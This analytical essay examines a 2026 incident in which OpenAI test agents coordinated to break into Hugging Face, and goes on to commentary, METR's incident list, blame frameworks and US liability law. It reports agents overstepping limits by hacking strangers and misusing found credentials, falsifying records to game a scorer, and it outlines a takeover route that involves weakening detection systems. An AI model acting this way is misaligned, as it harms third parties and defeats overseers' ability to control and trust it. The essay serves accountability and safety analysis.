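Training probably explains why the agents were inclined to cooperate, but nobody gave them the methods they used. Two agents independently thought of a personal mailbox on the board. Nobody used the first one, but other agents began to copy the second. Later, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began publishing digital keys so that others could check who wrote a message. They sent 429 signed messages, although at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

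### What Cotra concluded from the scale

Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR employees who investigated the attack, gave a far more alarming interpretation in a personal essay at the end of August. She found a large group of agents that shared research, talked members into sacrificing their own runs and worked on falsifying its own records. She had expected to find that a few agents had got out separately and gone looking for answer keys.

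Six months earlier, a typical documented case of cheating involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. Cotra wrote that, compared with those cases, the July attack felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. In the route to takeover she later described, agents would first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. They would then draw in newer models and gain control as the company handed more of its work to AI. Meanwhile, governments and armed forces would come to depend on the same AI systems. She thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within about six months.

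"More than halfway" is a judgement about how much the behaviour had changed, and there is no scale for measuring that. The remaining steps are also very different from anything the July agents did. A hidden operation would have to survive for months while people looked for it. Cotra says these agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, though she thinks they easily could have been if they had focused on fooling human investigators instead of the scorer. That is plausible, but we can't confirm it from the July records.

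Her observation about the change over six months is stronger because it doesn't depend on the forecast. An unpredictable text generator might produce one strange plan, but it is much harder to see why hundreds of copies would settle on the same plan and divide up the work unless something in their training or situation pushed them all the same way.

### "It was asked to do something, and it did it"

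Other sceptics think the agents were too obedient. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it", by cheating. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, also said the model was doing what it was asked. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Fortune that it "didn't deviate" from its fundamental goal. Mogull (2026), in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*, said the AI had gone rogue, but to achieve its defined objective.

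Buckley also uses the example of a dog. If an owner tells a dog to fetch a ball and leaves the garden gate open, the dog may go to the park to find one. The owner has only underestimated how literally the dog would take the command.

Whether this is right depends on what counts as the thing OpenAI asked for:

| What OpenAI asked for | Did the agents do it? |
|---|---|
| In words: exploit the target through the named flaw | No, they looked for ways around the requirement |
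| In the scoring: submit the correct flag | They tried to pass, but many held back a flag that would have passed |
| In purpose: show how well the model can exploit known flaws | No, a faked pass would have hidden this |

The sceptics' description fits only the scoring, and only imperfectly. Unlike Buckley's dog, which had no orders about the gate, the agents had instructions that limited their method. Hobbhahn told Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

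Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something. An agent whose task is to pass a test isn't doing what it was asked when it ruins its own run to help other agents. Many of these volunteers thought their own score was already lost, so they may have thought they were giving up little. But OpenAI hadn't asked agents to help each other or to take assignments from each other. METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour listed helping other agents as a reason for 21 of them, and an assignment from another agent as a reason for 25.

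Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, said that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless developers explicitly train them otherwise, according to NYU's *What Went Wrong*. His explanation avoids the question of whether the agents obeyed. On this view, what an instruction leaves out matters more than what it includes, and training has to make up for the omissions.

### Why an obedient agent could still be dangerous

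Häggström accepts most of Buckley's facts, including that the agents kept the objective OpenAI had given them. But he objects to treating "didn't go rogue" as reassurance. The AI in the paperclip thought experiment also keeps the objective it was given, and it destroys the world. If that AI didn't go rogue either, the phrase doesn't imply that there is nothing to worry about.

He is right that the absence of malice doesn't limit the damage. But the comparison to an AI that turns the world into paperclips exaggerates how single-minded the July agents were. That AI would presumably keep going even if somebody reminded it of the rules. A few of the July agents refused to join the attack, and one stopped until another agent told it to go on. In Anthropic's re-runs, a clear and recent instruction often worked on other models.

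Alexander's account fits this untidiness better. Early language models mostly imitated text, and for a while people hoped this made the old worries about goals irrelevant. Companies then trained models on coding, hacking and other tasks where success could be measured. Alexander expects this training to give models goals at several levels: succeeding at the task in front of them, repeating the kinds of action that brought success before, and acquiring abilities that are useful for almost anything.

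His example of a repeated action comes from GPT-5.1, an earlier OpenAI model, which would silently open a calculator and add 1 and 1 on about 5% of unrelated questions, apparently because training had rewarded using the calculator. Nobody had asked for this, and it served no goal in the conversation. The help that agents gave each other in July could have a similar origin, since OpenAI had rewarded collaboration in other settings. If so, the agents were partly pursuing a goal and partly repeating behavior that training had rewarded, and neither "it did what it was told" nor the paperclip story fully describes them.

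### Was the capability surprising?

In July, Newport wrote that the attack revealed no "surprising, devious new capability", because OpenAI had built these systems to break into servers. Woodward agreed that the methods weren't new, but was struck by how the agent combined several flaws and continued into a live system. Buckley rejects the word "rogue" but thinks security professionals should take this ability seriously. In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Shea-Blymyer called it "the highest level of autonomy that we've seen" in a hacking operation by a language model.

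Newport wrote his first post before METR and OpenAI published their long reports. He later described the messages between unrelated loops as the most unexpected part of the incident.

Alexander wasn't at all surprised, and he draws the opposite conclusion to Newport's. Models had been cheating on tests for years and had recently reached expert level at hacking, so he thinks somebody should have seen this coming. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he also answers people who found the limited damage reassuring. He says a doctor wouldn't judge a cancer by the mild cough that may be its first symptom. The comparison works only if later incidents are likely to be worse, and Alexander thinks they are, because AI keeps improving.

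Newton and Häggström both report hearing from readers or correspondents who went further than Newport and suspected a publicity stunt. That seems unlikely, because Hugging Face had gone to the authorities before either company knew whose agents were responsible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that the company paused training afterwards, and Alexander doubts that it would invent an incident that forced it to do so.

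### Tesla, AlphaFold and Cicero

Newport argues that if powerful AI were inclined to go rogue, other powerful systems should show signs of it. He gives three examples: Tesla's self-driving software, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, and Meta's Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, a board game that depends on negotiation. None has broken out of anything, and Newport says this is because they don't rely on a language model as their main source of plans.

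These systems have had very little opportunity to misbehave as the July agents did. AlphaFold takes a description of a protein and produces a structure. It can't run a shell command, so it would have a clean record whatever its disposition. Cicero can only message other players and move pieces on a board. A fair comparison would give some other kind of planner the tools, the impossible task and the several days that OpenAI's agents had.

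Cicero also contains a language model, which writes the messages to other players while separate planning software chooses the moves. This fits Newport's narrower claim that a language model is safer when something else makes the plans, but not a general suspicion of language models.

Planners that aren't language models also misbehave sometimes. The boat-racing agent that never finished its course was trained by reinforcement learning. It cheated in a game, so it could do no harm beyond the race.

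Newport's readers also objected on practical grounds that none of the three systems can write software or look for security flaws, and that having a person approve every step doesn't scale. One reader added that Google's parent company owns DeepMind and Elon Musk controls both Tesla and an AI company, so both could easily switch to a different kind of planner if it worked better. Companies sometimes stick with inferior technology, but the argument is still somewhat persuasive.

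For security work, Newport would replace the agent loop with a person conversing with a model trained on hacking. This would very likely have prevented the July attack, since a person would have had to carry out each step. It would also have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to find out what the model could do alone. Involving a person is also weaker protection than it sounds, since the testers in Anthropic's approval study let most dangerous commands through.

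### Do quotations from the chain of thought prove anything?

OpenAI's report quotes an agent that wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Newport objects that such passages may be unrelated to what produced the agent's actions. He cites studies in which models invented plausible reasoning that didn't reflect how they had reached an answer. He says that using selected quotations to imply a sentient being with malicious intent "borders on research malpractice".

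Newport's argument against malice is fair, and Anthropic's experiments support it. When the company added evidence that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model wrote about that possibility far more often but its actions hardly changed, so what it wrote about its surroundings was a poor guide to what it would do.

But in the same experiments, Anthropic changed the evidence the model saw and counted its actions, so the results don't depend on whether the model's explanations were sincere. Opus 4.7 carried on when it saw that a company was real but stopped when a message forbade access.

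Alexander also cites a case in which Claude Mythos came across the answer key to a test while Anthropic was translating the model's internal activity into words. The translation included thoughts about covering its tracks. This evidence doesn't rely on the chain of thought, but such translations can also be wrong, so it is suggestive at best.

The July agents on the board had the correct flag, didn't submit it, and spent about three days trying to get around a check that didn't exist. This is easiest to explain by saying that they believed the check was real. One of Newport's readers defended this way of talking, which philosophers call the intentional stance. Treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals is justified when it leads to testable predictions, and it doesn't require the system to be conscious.

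In this case, one would predict that agents would submit the flag and leave Hugging Face alone if they learned that the scorer checked only the flag. METR couldn't test this because it had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers had no access either.

### Forty-four earlier incidents

Newport blames careless testing at OpenAI as well as the loop. A badly run test seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because similar behaviour has been recorded elsewhere. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, two months before the attack.

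| Where METR found them | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's published reports on its own models | 21 |
| METR's tests of models that companies had shared with it | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR scores each case separately for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved some of both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

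The list can't show how often agents misbehave, because METR doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong. It also depends on what companies choose to publish. Nearly half the cases come from Anthropic's reports, which probably reflects Anthropic's openness more than its models' conduct. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only the ones it considered most interesting. Since the list covers only agents that knowingly overstepped, some entries presumably rely on the kind of written reasoning that Newport distrusts.

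Even so, the list makes a single botched test an unlikely explanation. METR believes most of the 24 cases from public sources happened during real use. One mitigating factor Alexander grants for the July attack is that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, but that excuse doesn't apply to an agent doing ordinary work.

The 44 cases don't refute Newport's broader claim, because they all involve the kind of agent he warns about. He treats the break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed after OpenAI's as part of the same trend. A list of incidents can show that the problem extends beyond one company, but it can't separate the effect of the loop from that of the training.

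The July attack also went further than anything on the list in that agents falsified records, which appeared in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined. The falsified records METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, but a human investigator would have read the same records.

METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers could run the models involved in similar situations and search the training data for earlier signs of the behaviour. Ideally, they would also see what changes when developers remove parts of that data. If an otherwise identical agent then largely stopped overreaching, Newport would have to blame the loop less.

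## Who is to blame when nobody intended the harm?

Critics of the word "rogue" are mostly worried about who gets the blame. Heidy Khlaaf thinks that talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI avoid blame. Hannes Cools similarly argued in The Philadelphia Inquirer that describing the agent as if it had acted alone reduces the pressure on the company whose staff switched off its safeguards.

In a widely read essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the July agents as three successive "civilizations". Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* quotes the economist Christian Catalini's reply that such language "points attention at the wrong problem and the wrong solution". Catalini blames a race between the companies, in which security gets less priority because it slows them down. Patel answered that nobody could make sense of the agents' behaviour without words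 like intention and collaboration. That may be true, but an accurate account of how the agents shared their work doesn't excuse the people who left them running.

Newport makes the same charge by comparing the agent to a dog wearing a weedwacker, since nobody would blame the dog. He calls it "spectacularly negligent" to run a hacking agent for days without monitoring it, and suspects that AI companies would rather the public be frightened than angry. If anything, the comparison is too kind to OpenAI, because most dog owners didn't breed their dog, while OpenAI trained the model and made it persistent before leaving it unmonitored with the tools.

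### Does "misaligned" excuse the developer?

In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) extend the complaint to the more technical word, "misaligned". They want investigators to treat the July attack as a series of ordinary failures in a company's safeguards. They warn that investigators who start from the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it. OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" does not mention any people.

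A misaligned model is a faulty product, and blaming a crash on a car's brakes doesn't clear the company that made them. If OpenAI's training produced a model that would attack strangers to pass a test, OpenAI is responsible for that as well as for the lack of supervision. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Zvi Mowshowitz likewise describes a colossal failure of supervision "on top of the misalignment and infrastructure failures".

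A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, compares the model to a person. People behave well mostly because they copy those around them and because of their upbringing, with laws and police as a last resort. OpenAI had removed only the equivalent of the police, so the post asks how the equivalents of imitation and upbringing could have failed so badly.

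Some evidence suggests that training was at fault. The LessWrong post *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just* describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on models that had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning but not yet safety training. These models became more likely to side with whatever was grading them, even against the wishes of their user or developer. According to the post, this doesn't prove what caused the July attack.

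Studying the model's behaviour can also produce evidence against its developer. OpenAI discovered that it had rewarded agents for getting around restrictions because it looked for the causes of the model's conduct. An investigation limited to supervision could have missed this. Language about the model's behaviour hasn't kept investigators away from the company either, although it could still affect what they ask. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

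Whether a model is called misaligned matters more when one company trained it and another deployed it. If the model that deleted PocketOS's database was misaligned, Anthropic, which trained it, takes some of the blame, but that blame returns to PocketOS if it simply gave a sound model too much access. In the July case, OpenAI had both trained and deployed the model, so neither description clears it of blame.

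### Can people be responsible for what they couldn't predict?

Casey Newton argues in Platformer that AI companies are responsible for their models but don't fully control them. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias doubts that both can be true of a machine that learns. He starts from the usual view that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing enough about what a machine will do and being able to make it do something else.

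The maker of an ordinary machine can meet this condition because the machine follows rules that somebody wrote. A learning machine develops its own rules from experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a new situation. Matthias concludes that blaming them would be unjust. The machine isn't a suitable target for blame either, so nobody is responsible for some harms. He thought society would have to live with this gap because it was unlikely to give up such machines.

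People are often responsible for harms they couldn't predict in detail. Somebody who sets off fireworks in a crowded room is to blame if a coat catches fire, even though they didn't know whose it would be. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that an agent would find Hugging Face passwords in a public dataset on the morning of 10 July, but that alone may not clear the company of blame for the attack.

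This objection is stronger when a company has many customers. Suppose it sells a coding agent to 10,000 customers, each with a one in 1,000 chance of losing a database in a given year. The company can't say which customers will lose one, but it should expect about ten losses and can be almost certain of at least one. To each customer, a loss seems unlikely. The company therefore knows much more about the danger than any of its customers do.

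Matthias was also writing about machines that continue to learn while people use them. Today's language models normally don't, so a developer can run a model repeatedly to estimate how often it goes wrong. The developer can often decide from that estimate whether a precaution is worthwhile.

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, counters in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap exists depends on how people design these systems and whom they agree to hold accountable, not on the technology alone. A company still chooses whether to release a system it can't predict.

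Matthias may be right about a smaller class of cases. Suppose the developer tests thoroughly, the user keeps backups and limits access, and the agent still does damage in a way nobody had reason to expect. It would be unfair to blame anyone for that. But the victim has still lost something, and whether someone else should compensate the victim is a separate question from whether anyone did wrong.

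### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control over the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

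One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, with confusing readings, and they made serious mistakes. Years of automation had left them with little practice at this, but much of the public discussion was about pilot error.

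Amazon did something similar when it blamed its December outage on user error, which in effect blamed the engineer closest to it. Engineers have some control over the agents they start, so they may deserve part of the blame. But somebody at Amazon had also decided what permissions engineers would have and whether agents could use them.

Approval buttons could easily produce more crumple zones, because Anthropic's experiment with testers showed that people approve most of the dangerous commands they are shown. A company that knows this and still makes a person's click its only protection knows that the protection will usually fail, but the approval will be in the name of the person who clicked.

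Calling an agent rogue shifts blame to the machine, and calling the harm user error shifts it to the nearest person. Either way, the organisations that designed the system may get less than their share of the blame.

### Three tests for sharing blame

Three questions can help to divide blame more fairly:

- **Prevention:** who could have stopped the harm at a reasonable cost?
- **Foresight:** who knew, or should have known, that harm of this kind was likely enough to guard against?
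- **Gain:** who benefited from running the risk?

Prevention and foresight are close to Matthias's conditions for control. The words "at a reasonable cost" matter because almost everybody involved in an accident could have prevented it somehow, even if only by closing their business.

Benefiting from a risk is a weaker reason for blame, since it is not wrong if one neither knew about the risk nor controlled it. But a party that profits from a risk has a stronger duty to spend money on reducing it, and it is unfair for that party to keep the profit and leave strangers with the losses.

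Shares of blame needn't add up to 100%. If a burglar gets in only because two people each forgot to lock a different door, neither person's mistake makes the other any less careless.

### Who was to blame at PocketOS?

Nobody wanted the agent to delete PocketOS's database, and each of four companies controlled a different part of what happened.

| Party | Could it have prevented the loss? | Could it have foreseen it? | What did it gain? |
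|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the user | Yes, with a recent backup stored elsewhere | In general, but not that this token could delete storage | Faster, cheaper programming |
| Cursor, maker of the scaffold | Probably, by stopping the request for approval | Yes, as a known danger of coding agents | Revenue from the product |
| Anthropic, developer of the model | Partly, through better training | Yes, as a tendency but not in this setting | Revenue from the model |
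| Railway, the host | Yes, with a delay it already used elsewhere | Yes, from another customer's loss | Hosting revenue and a simpler service |

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had reason to know that agents sometimes delete databases, because the Replit case had happened nine months earlier. He couldn't easily have known what the token allowed, but a recent backup stored with another company would have protected him whether the cause was an agent, a tired employee or a fire. He also owed this precaution to the rental businesses that depended on his software and had no say in how he used agents.

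Cursor controlled the step at which the model's text became a real request. The rules in the agent's prompt show that somebody had thought about destructive commands, but nothing in the scaffold enforced them. The deletion was a single web request, so the danger would have been harder to recognise than with a familiar delete command. A check could still have stopped the agent from using a password it had found by chance. If Crane had deliberately switched such a check off, he would bear more of the blame.

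Anthropic had no control over the token or the storage, but it did train a model that would use somebody else's credential to fix a problem, and its own records contain a similar case. Better training might have helped, though it is unclear how much. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, the same Claude model overstepped far more often in some products than in others, which suggests that the scaffold's maker has a lot of influence over how a given model behaves.

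Railway does worst if we consider both who could have prevented the harm and who could have foreseen it. It already delayed deletions made on its website, and another customer's loss had shown that deletions by program were dangerous without the same delay. Railway extended the delay to them soon after the PocketOS accident, so the change can't have been impractical. In Railway's defence, programmers usually expect a request to take effect at once.

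Anthropic and Cursor had the most influence over whether an agent would try to delete the database, while Railway and PocketOS had the most influence over how much lasting damage an attempt would do. Blaming only "the AI" or "the user" would leave out at least two of the four companies.

### Why Hugging Face is a simpler case

OpenAI trained the main model in the July attack, built the test environment, gave the agents their tasks and decided when to stop. All three tests therefore point mainly to OpenAI.

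OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days from the first warning, on 26 May, to 29 July, when the company found a last copy of the research model still running. It had not shut the research models down until 23 July, a week after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Stopping the tests earlier would have meant losing time and some results, but that would have been reasonable to avoid an attack on another company.

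The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* describes the escape as unforeseen by the developers. That is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times report, cited by Newport, that OpenAI had received a warning about a possible "breakaway hacking incident" after early tests showed weak safeguards.

The timeline by Nguyen and colleagues exaggerates one warning by connecting the 27 June alert with the full size of the board that agents built after the July restart. The staff on call in June saw something smaller, but it was still reason enough to stop and investigate.

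It is less clear who gained. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was using "increasingly aggressive training methods in its race against Anthropic", which supports Catalini's point about incentives. But the public also benefits when a company finds out how dangerous a model is before releasing it. This defence is weaker than usual for the July tests, because most of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

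The victims' positions also differ. PocketOS had chosen to use an agent and hoped to benefit from it. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and gained nothing from it, but suffered a security incident as a result. Its server had a flaw, and better security might have kept the agents out, but that doesn't make Hugging Face share the blame for the intrusion. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said on 31 July that there should be a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, although his company was not planning to sue.

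The easiest people to blame would be the on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the run could continue. They made a bad decision, but other people had designed the test and left it without monitoring. Blaming only the staff would make them a crumple zone in Elish's sense.

### An email account and five possible culprits

Blame is harder to assign in a much smaller accident. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to get agents to misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to email, chat and a computer's command line. Each agent had an owner who controlled its settings, but other people could send it messages.

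In the first case study, a researcher called Natalie asked Ash, an agent belonging to another researcher, Chris, to keep a made-up password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. It asked her to confirm, and she did. Ash then wiped Chris's email setup on its machine and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the provider's server, and Chris had to reinstall everything.

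A careful agent should ask before doing something drastic, and Ash did. It asked the wrong person, because the account wasn't Natalie's.

Shapira and colleagues consider five parties that might be to blame: Natalie, who made the request; Ash, the agent that carried it out; Chris, who set no access controls; OpenClaw's developers, who gave the agent unrestricted access to the command line; and the provider of the model, which complied under pressure. They don't choose among the five, and conclude that responsibility in such systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". Ash isn't really a candidate, because they say they mean the responsibility of people and institutions.

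The three tests narrow the list somewhat. Natalie could have prevented the damage by saying no, and the word "nuclear" gave her fair warning. Chris could have limited whose requests the agent would act on. The model's provider might have prevented the damage by training the model to check who has authority over an account, though the damage depended heavily on Ash's access.

OpenClaw's developers look less guilty than the list suggests. The web version of *Agents of Chaos* explains that the researchers gave their agents unrestricted access "in contrast to the default settings". They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice that its agents aren't meant for several users at once and that untrusted people shouldn't be able to message them directly. The researchers were looking for failures and everyone had agreed to take part, so nobody did anything very wrong. An office manager who set up an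 agent the same way would have less of an excuse.

Shapira and colleagues are reluctant to assign blame partly because of a basic limitation of the models. A model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's request and the contents of an email as text in the same prompt, and can't reliably verify who wrote what. The agents therefore tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent. Until developers solve this, owners can't be sure that an agent will act only for them, however clear their instructions are.

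The paper recommends that builders and deployers at least state what human oversight exists, what it can realistically achieve and which failures it won't prevent. This would make it easier to judge, after an accident, whether someone could have foreseen it. For example, an owner who has read that an agent is safe for only one user can't claim not to have known the risk of letting twenty people use it.

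## Who is liable in law?

Newport wrote of the July attack that OpenAI built "an unreliable and dangerous system which committed a felony. That's a crime." American prosecutors would have trouble proving a crime, because the main hacking statute depends on what some person intended or knew. Civil claims, in which victims seek compensation and states seek penalties, often require less proof of anyone's state of mind. All the lawsuits over the attack so far are civil.

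### Why hacking law fits badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. When GTG-1002's operators approved a break-in, they had that intent, even though Claude wrote the commands. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, chose their own target. A program can't be a defendant, and nobody has shown that any person at OpenAI meant to get into Hugging Face's servers or knew that agents were doing so.

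American courts can attribute an employee's intent to the employer, but only if some employee had that intent. OpenAI's on-call staff knew on 27 June that agents were misusing Artifactory, which ran on OpenAI's own network, but that does not mean they knew agents would break into another company two weeks later.

Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that the offence in section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the Act, which has a recklessness standard, might cover a company that deliberately disables safeguards while leaving a connection to the outside. But the recklessness standard applies only to the damage, and the prosecutor must still prove that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. The offence fits an intruder who crashes a server by accident much better than a company that never meant to access the server. Victims can also sue under the Act, but they have to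 prove the same violation, and the Act rules out claims for negligently designed software.

Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court applied this to defendants who believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the July tests, but a prosecutor would need evidence that somebody left them off to avoid finding out. A company that repeated the test today, knowing what happened last time, would be in a weaker position.

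The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reported in September that the FBI had not announced any investigation. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", a group that would not include OpenAI on the known facts.

According to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026), Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to "AI agent operators". The bill would change little if it applied only to operators who knew about the break-in, but without that requirement an operator could be criminally liable for an accident.

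### The lawsuits so far

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, but it indicated that it would not sue, and in September Nvidia agreed to buy it. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that this persuaded Tyler Whitmer, founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), that someone else should sue. LASST filed what appears to be the first lawsuit over the attack, against OpenAI, on 29 September.

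LASST relies on California's own hacking law, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes somebody or something else to access it. The word "causes" fits a company whose agents accessed the computer. Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue directly under that law, so LASST sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge unlawful business practices through which they have lost money or property.

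LASST claims as its loss the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This type of claim has some precedent. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can lose money by diverting staff to counter a threat to its mission, as long as the work wasn't part of the lawsuit.

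LASST is suing for a court order, not damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers, including through agents. It is unclear whether OpenAI would violate the order if an agent broke in without anybody at the company knowing. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, he alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI let agents enter other people's systems and misled the public about how safely it tested them. The second allegation is more conventional because it concerns what OpenAI told people and doesn't require the court to decide anything about an agent's intentions.

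Bonta's other claim is public nuisance, which means unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to. He argues that OpenAI's tests put anyone with a connected computer at risk, though most Californians have suffered nothing from the tests except that risk. Courts have disagreed about how far such claims can go. A California appeal court accepted one against makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021.

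The attorney general says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are not 80 confirmed attacks. California wants up to $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for each violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty violations would bring combined penalties of up to $400,000. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered were a violation, the maximum would be about $88 million. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

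An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's suit singles out one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Legal basis | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August | Alabama's attorney general | Consumer protection law | Obtain documents from OpenAI by subpoena |
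| 28 September | Florida's attorney general | A motion in an existing lawsuit | Stop OpenAI developing models without independent oversight |
| 29 September | LASST | State hacking law, through the Unfair Competition Law | A court order |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Court orders, penalties and profits |

Before Alabama issued its subpoena, 15 Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding that it stop such tests until it could show they were under control, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (2026).

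Anthropic has faced less legal action over its own incidents. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was also examining Anthropic, but both new lawsuits name only OpenAI. Nobody had reported a ruling or settlement in either by early December.

### What AB 316 changes

LASST also relies on the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers civil cases against anyone who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, such a defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

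The bill's sponsors worried about a rule called intervening cause. Under this rule, someone who leaves a ladder out may escape liability if a stranger uses it in a quite unexpected way, because the stranger's act breaks the chain of causes. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, developers could use an AI's independence to escape liability in the same way, for example after a system misdiagnosed a patient. Labour unions supported the bill, and according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, the technology trade group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

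Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI can therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agents did, but it can't argue that their acting on their own frees it from responsibility. The two arguments would rely on much of the same evidence.

AB 316 also doesn't create a new right to sue. LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. If OpenAI answers that nobody there knew about the attack, LASST could argue that this is the defence AB 316 forbids, in different words. OpenAI would have the stronger argument on the wording, because LASST must prove knowledge as part of its claim. No court has decided the point.

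### What counts as reasonable care?

In a negligence claim, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. The claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone knew about the attack. California's civil code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill", which makes it easier to prove a duty of care.

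What counts as reasonable care depends on what the defendant should have known, so the standard changed during the summer of 2026. Before July, a company might have argued that nobody expected a test agent to break into a stranger's servers, but that argument is now very weak, particularly for OpenAI. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes OpenAI's statement that such incidents are "something we expect to become more commonplace". California also cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company foresaw the danger.

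Following common practice helps a defendant but doesn't rule out liability. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems and on prompts to keep test models in check. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat company lost two barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court held the company liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

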